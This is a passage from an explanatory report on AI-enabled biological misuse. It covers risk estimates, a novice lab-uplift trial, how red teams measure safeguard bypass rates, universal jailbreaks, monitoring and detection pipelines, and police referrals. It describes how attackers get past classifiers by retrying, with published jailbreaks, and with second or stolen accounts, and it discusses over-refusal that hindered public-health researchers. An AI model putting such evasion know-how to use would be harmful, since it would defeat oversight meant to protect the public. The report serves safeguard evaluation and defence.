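Nearly half of the increase to 1.1% comes from assuming that more graduates and others would try once their odds improved. If the share who try stayed at today's level, the yearly chance would rise to about 0.7%. Righetti shows that the effects of the attempt rate and the success rate multiply. Raising the graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone keeps the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising the rate at which they try to one per million alone keeps it below 33,000, but doing both takes it above 100,000.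 So a developer who tests only whether a model improves laboratory skill could miss much of the danger.

Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, to review his work and give their own estimates. Their combined medians were a little lower than his. They put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1% today (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with the AI (0.1% to 3.3%), and deaths at 2,000 today and 8,000 with the AI. This agreement is weaker support for his estimates because the reviewers had read a draft containing his numbers, which may have pulled their answers towards his. For some inputs, individual reviewers' ranges did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew at each step, with the median reviewer's range covering about a factor of ten for the number of people, a hundred for the yearly chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

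### A trial in a real laboratory

The calculation assumes an AI system that greatly improves laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the chatbots of summer 2025 could do that. Righetti was one of the senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

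Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use routinely. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

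Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so the result is compatible with AI helping a fair amount or not at all. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

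The individual tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 69% grew the cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

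Some of the difficulty came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Beginners were ill-equipped to notice these errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and the AI group's opinion of the chatbots fell during the trial.

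If AI made the graduates and others in Righetti's calculation 1.4 times as likely to succeed and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.17%. At the top of the range, with success 2.6 times as likely, it would reach 0.21%, still far below 1%. The comparison is rough, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to join the steps into one process. An attacker would find all of that harder, but could study in the evenings, which the trial's rules forbade.

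### How forecasters reacted

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest off. They overestimated how well beginners would do, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

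The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The small change makes sense if most of them thought the risk came mainly from accidents and skilled people, since a trial with beginners is hardly relevant to either.

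Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to suppose that a later trial found a fivefold effect, with 25% of the AI group succeeding and 5% of the internet group. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. Righetti's scenario produces a sevenfold increase, but it includes a larger, elevenfold improvement in the graduates' skill and his figures exclude accidents, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The forecasters didn't expect such a trial result soon. They predicted that in repeats with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

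### Newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the result may not hold for their successors. AI also appears much more helpful in tests done on computers than it did in the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, according to Transformer. But o3 was one of the models available in the trial by Hong and colleagues, so a model can score very high on such a test and still give beginners little visible benefit in the laboratory.

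Before releasing its Beam model, the AI developer Reflection ran a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous historical virus. Some used Beam and others used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Reflection acknowledges the small sample and one extreme result, which are reasons to doubt that the trial could have detected an effect. The participants also did no laboratory work, though Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

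Larger developers have become more cautious. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3, a tier of its safety policy that requires stronger protections. Anthropic judged that the model did not need the next tier, but said it was unsure how its test results translate into real-world uplift. Classifications like these determine which safeguards a company applies, but they don't measure how many more people could succeed. A company may reasonably move a model up a tier because it can no longer rule out that the model would provide serious help.

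### Skill, motive and the overlap between them

Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, an essay from early 2024, argues against worrying about AI models in particular. Making a biological weapon takes specialised equipment, hands-on skill and a lot of experimentation. The essay argues that a chatbot can't supply these and that people who already have them don't need its help. It recommends controls on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA instead. It relies partly on a study by the research institute RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

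Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argued in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that the early studies providing this kind of evidence were few, small and tied to the models of 2023. They also argued that hands-on skill was becoming less necessary, because machines can do a growing share of laboratory work and researchers can rent some of them remotely. The 2026 laboratory trial is stronger evidence than the RAND study for the sceptics' view of complete beginners, because it tested people's work at the bench and not just their plans.

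The sceptics' argument is weaker for people between novices and experts. A student with some training may know enough to ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer, but not enough to finish the work alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such users may gain more from AI than novices do. Transformer found that most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed still worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Disgruntled virologists start much closer to success, but there are far fewer of them, which is why the largest increase in Righetti's scenario comes from the graduates.

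Sceptics also point to motive. Most terrorists aren't trying to kill as many people as possible, and many want publicity for a cause that an epidemic would not serve. A contagious disease could also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State told their scientists to work on weapons that don't spread from person to person, and neither group seems to have become more interested in biological weapons after Covid-19. Righetti counters that a lone attacker has fewer allies to protect, and that some extremist ideologies, such as those of doomsday cults, could justify indiscriminate killing.

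AI could increase the number of people with both the skill and the motive to kill by giving skill to those who already have the motive, as Amodei fears. It could also make more people want to try, because an attempt would take less time and be more likely to succeed. A project that takes a year and has a 1% chance of success attracts almost nobody, but some of the people it puts off might consider one that takes three months and has a 20% chance. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate at which graduates try, though he has no data on the size of the effect.

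Dividing all of Righetti's rates of trying by ten lowers his estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic with the AI to about 0.1%, which is below his figure for today, and multiplying them by ten raises it to about 11%. More laboratory trials can't show which rates are right, because the participants are volunteers who have no wish to hurt anyone. Intelligence agencies may know more about how many people have tried, but they rarely publish it.

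## Measuring how often a model's safeguards fail

A developer can attack its own safeguards as often as it likes, but nobody can run an experiment to count the people who want to start an epidemic. Safeguards are therefore the part of the miss rate, *m*, with the most evidence. Tests measure either the bypass rate or the time an expert needs to get past the safeguards. Converting either figure into a miss rate requires assumptions about how attackers behave.

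### How a safeguard test works

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, sets out how developers should evaluate their safeguards. A developer first writes down what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is enough. AISI wants outsiders to gather or check the evidence, which makes sense because a developer with a finished model has a strong interest in passing.

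*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might gather this evidence. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would need. The developer then pays a red team (people who attack a system to find its faults) to get useful answers to those requests.

A grader compares each answer with the one the same model gives when its safeguards are off. An answer scores 1 if it is just as helpful and 0 if it is no help at all. This comparison matters because a jailbreak can make a model much less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on very hard science questions using two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A test that counted every reply other than a refusal as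 a safeguard failure would have missed this difference.

The test also records how many hours each member of the red team spends. Hours are often more informative than a percentage, because the percentage depends on how many hopeless requests the team happens to send. A developer can also compare the hours with what an attacker stands to gain. If it takes 50 hours to get past the safeguards and the model's help saves only 20, most attackers would do better without the model. Clymer and colleagues estimate risk by feeding the hours into a model of how long would-be attackers persist. Without some way to link test results to risk, a developer has what the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls a "patchwork of disconnected evidence", and can't tell from it whether to release the model.

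Account bans complicate the test, because people who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for faults. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open and adding time to a person's total whenever the system would have banned them. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. For example, if getting a replacement account takes 10 hours, three bans add 30 hours.

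The result is a cautious estimate only if the red team is at least as good as the real attackers. Clymer and colleagues consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A skilled red team should get past the safeguards faster than these novices would. But a professional criminal group or a government might need less time than the red team, so the result could overstate the protection against them.

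### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this kind at Anthropic. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. It used a language model to generate examples of both and trained classifiers on them. It then invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude protected by these classifiers. Participants tried to make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions the model answered. About 183 people took an active part and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more.

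Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions in even half the detail of the unsafeguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six. If only fully detailed answers count, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining all of their reports. The hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a developer could greatly raise or lower its measured bypass rate by choosing different questions.

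This prototype showed that classifiers can resist a determined red team, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Few people would pay for a model that refuses so many of their requests.

Anthropic then built a more usable version, this time to block information about chemical weapons. It tested 5,681 jailbreaks of kinds not in the classifiers' training data. Claude's refusal training alone blocked 14% of them, and adding the classifiers raised this to 95%. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. But the jailbreaks came from a fixed list, so nobody revised them after each refusal.

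In a separate comparison, Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of the red team's queries against different combinations of safeguards. With no safeguards, about 16% of the queries produced a harmful answer. Refusal training brought this down to 14%, a classifier on the questions to 2%, and a second classifier on the answers to 0.5%. The other 84% failed even without safeguards, probably because the red team had reworded its questions so heavily that they no longer asked for the same thing. A company could therefore truthfully say that the full system stopped 99.5% of the queries, but this would overstate the safeguards' effect. The success rate with the full system was about 3% of the rate without safeguards.

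Anthropic has since redesigned the classifiers several times. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems using eight questions. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that the unsafeguarded model gives.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
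|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe inside the model first, classifier for suspicious cases | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

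The probe in the newest system reads patterns inside the model while it writes, as some of OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-6 Astra do. It adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made. The probe and an ordinary classifier also share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do, so together they catch more. The last column compares the classifiers' costs with each other, not with the cost of running the model. If the first system added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the newest adds less than 1%.

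One high-risk jailbreak in roughly 1,700 hours of work is a good result, but a single jailbreak is too few to rank the systems. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The newest system's lead over the two in the middle could easily be due to chance. The figures for cost and refusals are more reliable, because Anthropic measured the newest system on a month of real traffic. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, although AISI and other outside groups have tested versions of the system.

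### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, AISI could reliably extract forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

Jailbreaks have become harder to find, at least for the best-defended models. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, with requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the older model's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for the newer one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. However, someone prepared to spend months on a pathogen could also spend weeks looking for a jailbreak.

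Biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies estimates that jailbreaking a model takes about five hours of effort for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Simple, publicly available jailbreaks also work on some companies' models. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into defences. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence that an untested successor will resist attack.

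In a later test, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure predates those updates.

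In July 2026 Cisco researchers reported getting past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the human effort a jailbreak takes may become a less useful measure of safeguards.

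Such results are rarely comparable across companies. GPT-6 Astra's bypass rate on SecureBio's test was about 17%, while Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers let through about 5% of the jailbreaks in Anthropic's test. The two tests used different requests and different definitions of failure, so the higher rate doesn't show that Astra is easier to misuse.

### From a bypass rate to a miss rate

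If blocked requests have no consequences for the attacker, retrying can defeat even safeguards that rarely fail. When safeguards block 99% of harmful requests, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one useful answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a patient attacker will eventually get everything they need.

Suppose an attacker needs ten separate answers, and the developer has a 50% chance of catching and stopping them before they get each one. The attacker would obtain all ten with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so safeguards that work only half the time for each answer would stop about 999 attempts in 1,000.

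The same bypass rate can produce either outcome. Let *b* be the chance that a request gets a useful answer, and *c* the chance that it leads to the attacker being stopped for good. The attacker keeps asking until one of these happens, so the chance that the answer comes first is *b*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* and *c* are both 1%, that chance is 50%, as in the second example. The table keeps *b* at 1% and changes only *c*.

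| Chance per request of being stopped for good | Attacker gets ten answers, one at a time | Attacker needs only one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 91% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10% | less than one in a billion | 9% |

The right-hand column applies to an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak that the developer doesn't notice, and who can then get the other nine answers without further risk. In the third row, this raises the chance of getting all ten answers from 0.1% to 50%. The column assumes that a universal jailbreak is as easy to find as one that works for a single question, which is too pessimistic for a well-defended model. But if someone else publishes a universal jailbreak, the attacker doesn't have to search for one. AISI's ten-minute result came from a weakness of this kind. How quickly a developer finds and fixes published jailbreaks may therefore matter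 more than the bypass rate on the day of release.

The right-hand column also applies to a skilled person who lacks only one piece of information, with or without a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues interpret their own test with similar reasoning. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were useless, an attacker would complete a ten-step process 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). They present this calculation as an illustration because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult.

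These calculations also leave out the difficulty novices have spotting wrong answers, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. For most of its programme, Anthropic told participants which of their answers met its standard and let them try once more. A real attacker gets no such feedback and may spend weeks in the laboratory following bad advice.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a red team makes *n* independent attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and all of them fail. If the true bypass rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the team can be 95% confident that the bypass rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer needs 300 attempts without a bypass to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%, but no number of failed attempts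 can show that it is zero.

The rule's result depends on what counts as one test. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first programme found a universal jailbreak. If each person counts as one test, this suggests only that fewer than 1.6% of similar people would find one with similar effort. If 1,000 such people tried, as many as 16 might succeed. Counting every query as a test gives a much lower limit, but the queries aren't independent. Sending 1,000 slight variations on one bad idea reveals little more than sending ten.

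The rule also assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers, and they may not. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to the third system in the earlier table without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule, this would put the rate below one in 190,000 queries. But Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result, though sound evidence about its participants, was therefore poor evidence about more capable attackers.

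Payment rules can also limit a test. In the 2025 programme, an answer qualified for payment once it was half as detailed as the unsafeguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to look for a better one, whereas someone planning an attack would keep going. Attackers can also learn from each other's failures and use tools that did not exist at the time of the test. For all these reasons, 300 tests without a failure before release are weaker evidence of a failure rate below 1% than the formula implies.

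A test of one component can also miss faults elsewhere in the system. One report in the 2025 programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked, and the cause was an error in how Anthropic had connected it to the model. The red team therefore has to attack the complete system that customers will use, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes it.

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that keeps its red team working after release, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and updates its models every 24 hours with what it learns. Because fixes take time, the developer must also act before its risk estimate reaches the limit it has set. This is a much heavier commitment than testing only before release, but it addresses the main weakness of a clean test result, which is that the result goes out of date.

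### The cost of refusing too much

A developer can reduce its bypass rate by setting its classifiers to block at a lower level of suspicion. This stops a few more attackers, but it also blocks many more harmless users, because attackers are rare.

Anthropic's newest system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million queries a day would refuse 50,000 a day, or about 18 million a year. Righetti's central estimates imply about five attempts a year by lone attackers worldwide, even with an AI system that can coach them. If each attacker received 1,000 refusals, more than 99.9% of all refusals would still go to other people. Some of those people may be asking for things that nobody should have, but a single refusal is very weak evidence that someone is planning an attack.

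An average for all traffic also hides how unevenly refusals fall on users. If 1% of queries were about biology and all the refusals fell on them, the same system would refuse 5% of biology questions. A researcher who asks dozens of biology questions a day would then be refused at least once on most days, while most customers would never be refused. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable for questions related to chemistry.

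The people affected can include those who protect the public from disease. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who needed information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. If a safeguard slows the response to an outbreak, the resulting harm offsets some of the protection it provides.

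According to the same account, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make the company's models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on them. That choice also has drawbacks. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in summer 2025, hundreds of users began asking it about poisons and biological weapons. Specialists who later examined some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved in them. The conversations show that harmful answers reach ordinary customers as well as red teams, though asking such questions is not the same as attempting an attack.

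Better classifiers make the choice easier. Anthropic's prototype refused 44% of traffic. Its successor a year later refused 0.05% and held up well against a red team. Separate access for vetted scientists also helps, and CDC staff should be among the easiest customers to verify, provided the agency arranges access before an outbreak begins.

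## What happens after misuse is detected

A classifier can block an answer, but the person who asked for it can try again, so someone has to act on the classifier's flag before the attacker gets what they need. A flag can lead to a staff review, a ban and, in serious cases, a report to the police, who then have to investigate.

A police intervention that begins with a flag requires every step to succeed, unlike defence in depth, where any one of several controls can stop the attacker. If the flag, the review, the report and the investigation each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Even if classifiers flagged every case, this would rise only to 73%.

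### Where each step can fail

The Tumbler Ridge shooting involved guns rather than a pathogen, but it is unusually well documented at every step. OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's account in June 2025. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. In other cases, nothing is flagged because each message looks innocent or the developer keeps no record of a business customer's conversations.

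About a dozen OpenAI employees then discussed the account, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that the leaders rejected an internal recommendation to alert the police. OpenAI says it found no credible or imminent planning. Reviewers see only what a person types, and they often can't tell a plan from a fantasy or a story.

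OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, but the shooter had a second one. The company's systems for keeping banned users out missed it, and OpenAI found it only after the police released the shooter's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. A ban without a police report can backfire, because the person learns that the company has noticed them and their later activity becomes harder to follow.

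Police might not have prevented the attack even if OpenAI had warned them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that police already knew of the attacker's mental health problems and had once removed guns from the home, but the guns were later back there. A warning might have prompted officers to act again, or they might have just filed it with earlier concerns.

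### When a company tells the police

OpenAI told a Canadian broadcaster that it has a high threshold because an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder and reports raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

By late February 2026, OpenAI had changed its position. Malay Mail's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026) describes a letter in which the company told Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that it would report the same account if it discovered it today. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* adds that mental health and behavioural specialists now help review difficult cases, and that the criteria have become more flexible about targets, methods and dates. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan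 for carrying out the company's promises.

Outsiders can't yet judge whether the new criteria work. OpenAI reported 200 or more police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but, as Rijo points out, gave no baseline, so it is unclear whether the number has risen or what share of flagged accounts was referred. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of the year, about 300 times as many per quarter as the police referrals. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but mostly lets them decide whether to report a possible attack. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

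Companies have the same discretion over questions about biological weapons. OpenAI suspended the accounts of the hundreds of ChatGPT users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons but reported none of them to the authorities, according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation described in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Many of the users may have been curious or testing the system. People familiar with similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok could not tell whether those came from real efforts to make weapons.

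At least one ChatGPT case sounds more serious. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, says that a user who asked how to make a poison also said something about killing his parents. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, OpenAI responded publicly by restating its test of an imminent and credible risk. It is hard to see from the published facts why this user didn't meet that standard, although the rest of the conversation may explain it. The number of cases probably didn't prevent a referral, since OpenAI now makes more than 200 in a quarter.

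The law may eventually require developers to warn the police about more users. Canada's justice minister threatened legislation after Tumbler Ridge, and British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that the company had a duty to warn the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company. If one does, developers will have a strong reason to report many more people, most of whom will be harmless.

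### A million false alarms

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. Even software that flags 99% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 attackers and about 1.2 million innocent people. A flagged person would therefore have less than a one in 1,200 chance of being an attacker.

A thousand attackers is also a pessimistic guess. If there were only five, as in a typical year of Righetti's scenario with AI coaching, about one flag in 240,000 would be real.

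The example assumes a 0.1% false-alarm rate per person. If the rate were 0.1% per conversation instead, someone who had 1,000 innocent conversations would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

Companies deal with this by reviewing cases in stages. A quick check covers everyone, a more careful automated review covers the accounts it flags, and staff read only the remaining cases. The table assumes that each of the two later stages clears 99% of the innocent people who reach it, and that the automated review correctly flags 95% of the real attackers and staff correctly flag 90%.

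| Stage | Innocent people remaining | Attackers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1.2 billion | 1,000 |
| First automated check | 1.2 million | 990 |
| Careful automated review | 12,000 | 941 |
| Review by trained staff | 120 | 846 |

At half an hour per case, staff would need about 6,500 hours to review every user who reached the human review stage, compared with 600,000 hours to read all the original flags. But the later stages also clear some of the attackers. Ten of the 1,000 have escaped after the first check, and 154 have by the end. The results would also be worse if every stage made the same mistakes, because a second model that flags the same harmless words as the first won't clear 99% of the false alarms.

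With only five attackers, the same process would refer about 124 people to the police, and 120 of them would be innocent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the police follow up, since a discreet check by a trained investigator does much less harm than armed officers at the door. Before any referral, company employees would have read the private conversations of 12,000 innocent people, and software would have examined everyone's.

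In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the law professor Michael Geist compares this with asking Google to monitor people's emails and report on them. He thinks a lower, mandatory reporting threshold could harm privacy. The sociologist Mike Zajko adds that AI companies already hold large amounts of sensitive information and have wide discretion over how they use it, and that requiring them to share it with the police would make these concerns worse. Staged review means that humans scrutinize fewer people, but it still depends on automated surveillance of everyone.

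### Relying on monitoring instead of refusals

One way to reduce false alarms is to monitor fewer people. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, an essay written with GPT-4 and Claude 2 in mind, proposes this as part of a broader plan. It assumes jailbreaks will keep working and discusses how a developer could still prevent catastrophe.

The developer would first remove the most relevant biology from the main model's training data. Users who needed that knowledge would apply for a separate biology service, show a passport or similar proof of identity, and perhaps pay five times the usual price. Several different monitoring models would read their questions and the answers, and human experts would check the most suspicious exchanges. The developer would permanently ban anyone who tried to jailbreak the system. It would also permanently ban anyone the experts found working on bioterrorism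 and report them to the FBI. The biology model would still refuse dangerous requests, but the plan doesn't depend on those refusals.

If the biology service had a million users and all 1,000 attackers had to use it, the detector from the earlier example would flag about 1,000 innocent people and 990 attackers, so roughly half the flags would be correct.

The monitors can also work even if they are fairly unreliable, because an attacker has to get past them repeatedly. In the essay's example, experts can check only 0.1% of requests, and the monitors pick out a skilled attacker's dangerous request 5% of the time. If the attacker needs 100 answers, the chance that the monitors catch at least one request is still 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

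This result depends heavily on the number of requests and on how quickly the experts respond. In the last column below, the attacker has time to make 20 more requests before anyone acts on a flag.

| Requests the attacker needs | Stopped in time if experts act at once | Stopped in time if they act 20 requests later |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 30 | 79% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

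The essay assumes that a novice would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of requests, but acknowledges that the plan is much weaker if one to 30 very good answers are enough. A commenter on the essay argues that so few answers will eventually be enough, because a model with superhuman scientific ability could make real progress from a handful of questions. A human could check every request to a narrow biological design tool, but that would be impractical for a general chatbot.

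A delay matters less if the company also reports the attacker to the police. A ban is useless once someone has all the answers they need, but they may still face months of laboratory work, during which an investigation could stop them. The essay also suggests pausing accounts with many suspicious requests while experts review them.

The calculation treats each request as a separate chance of detection. If one attacker in ten finds a jailbreak that works against the biology model and all its monitors, at least 10% of attackers get through, however many requests they make. The essay therefore recommends using monitors that differ from one another and running tests in which expert red teams try to make about 50 varied requests without being caught.

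Identity checks have to work too, so that a banned person can't start again with a clean record. Someone using a stolen account can get past them without a false passport. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a stolen access key belonging to one company to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

Even a 99.4% detection rate could be too low if many people tried. Of 200 attackers who each needed 100 answers, about 1.2 would finish on average, and the chance that at least one did would be about 70%. The essay's remedy is to watch the number of cases. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into suspected weapons projects, for example, the developer would have to close the biology service or greatly strengthen its monitoring. The rule is sensible if the investigations reveal the problem before an attacker first succeeds.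 At Righetti's rate of about five attempts a year, an attacker would get all 100 answers roughly once in 30 years, and would still have to succeed in the laboratory.

### Scientists whose purpose is unclear

In five biological cases described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the company's own investigators could not be sure whether they were seeing bioterrorism. The essay, by contrast, assumes that a human expert will recognise it on sight.

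The first began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can help with vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the proposal, but Anthropic investigated further because the application placed the work at a military research institute.

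Anthropic found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. It banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' locations, and shared its findings with governments and other developers. Detection, review and reporting had all worked, but the ban didn't keep the operator out. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Claude later helped edit papers from the chikungunya research.

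In another case, a researcher planning experiments on avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, far more than the 100 requests in the essay's example. Many of the messages concerned ordinary tasks such as data analysis and editing, so Anthropic had less chance of catching the researcher than the essay's calculation suggests for that many requests. The classifiers kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was limited.

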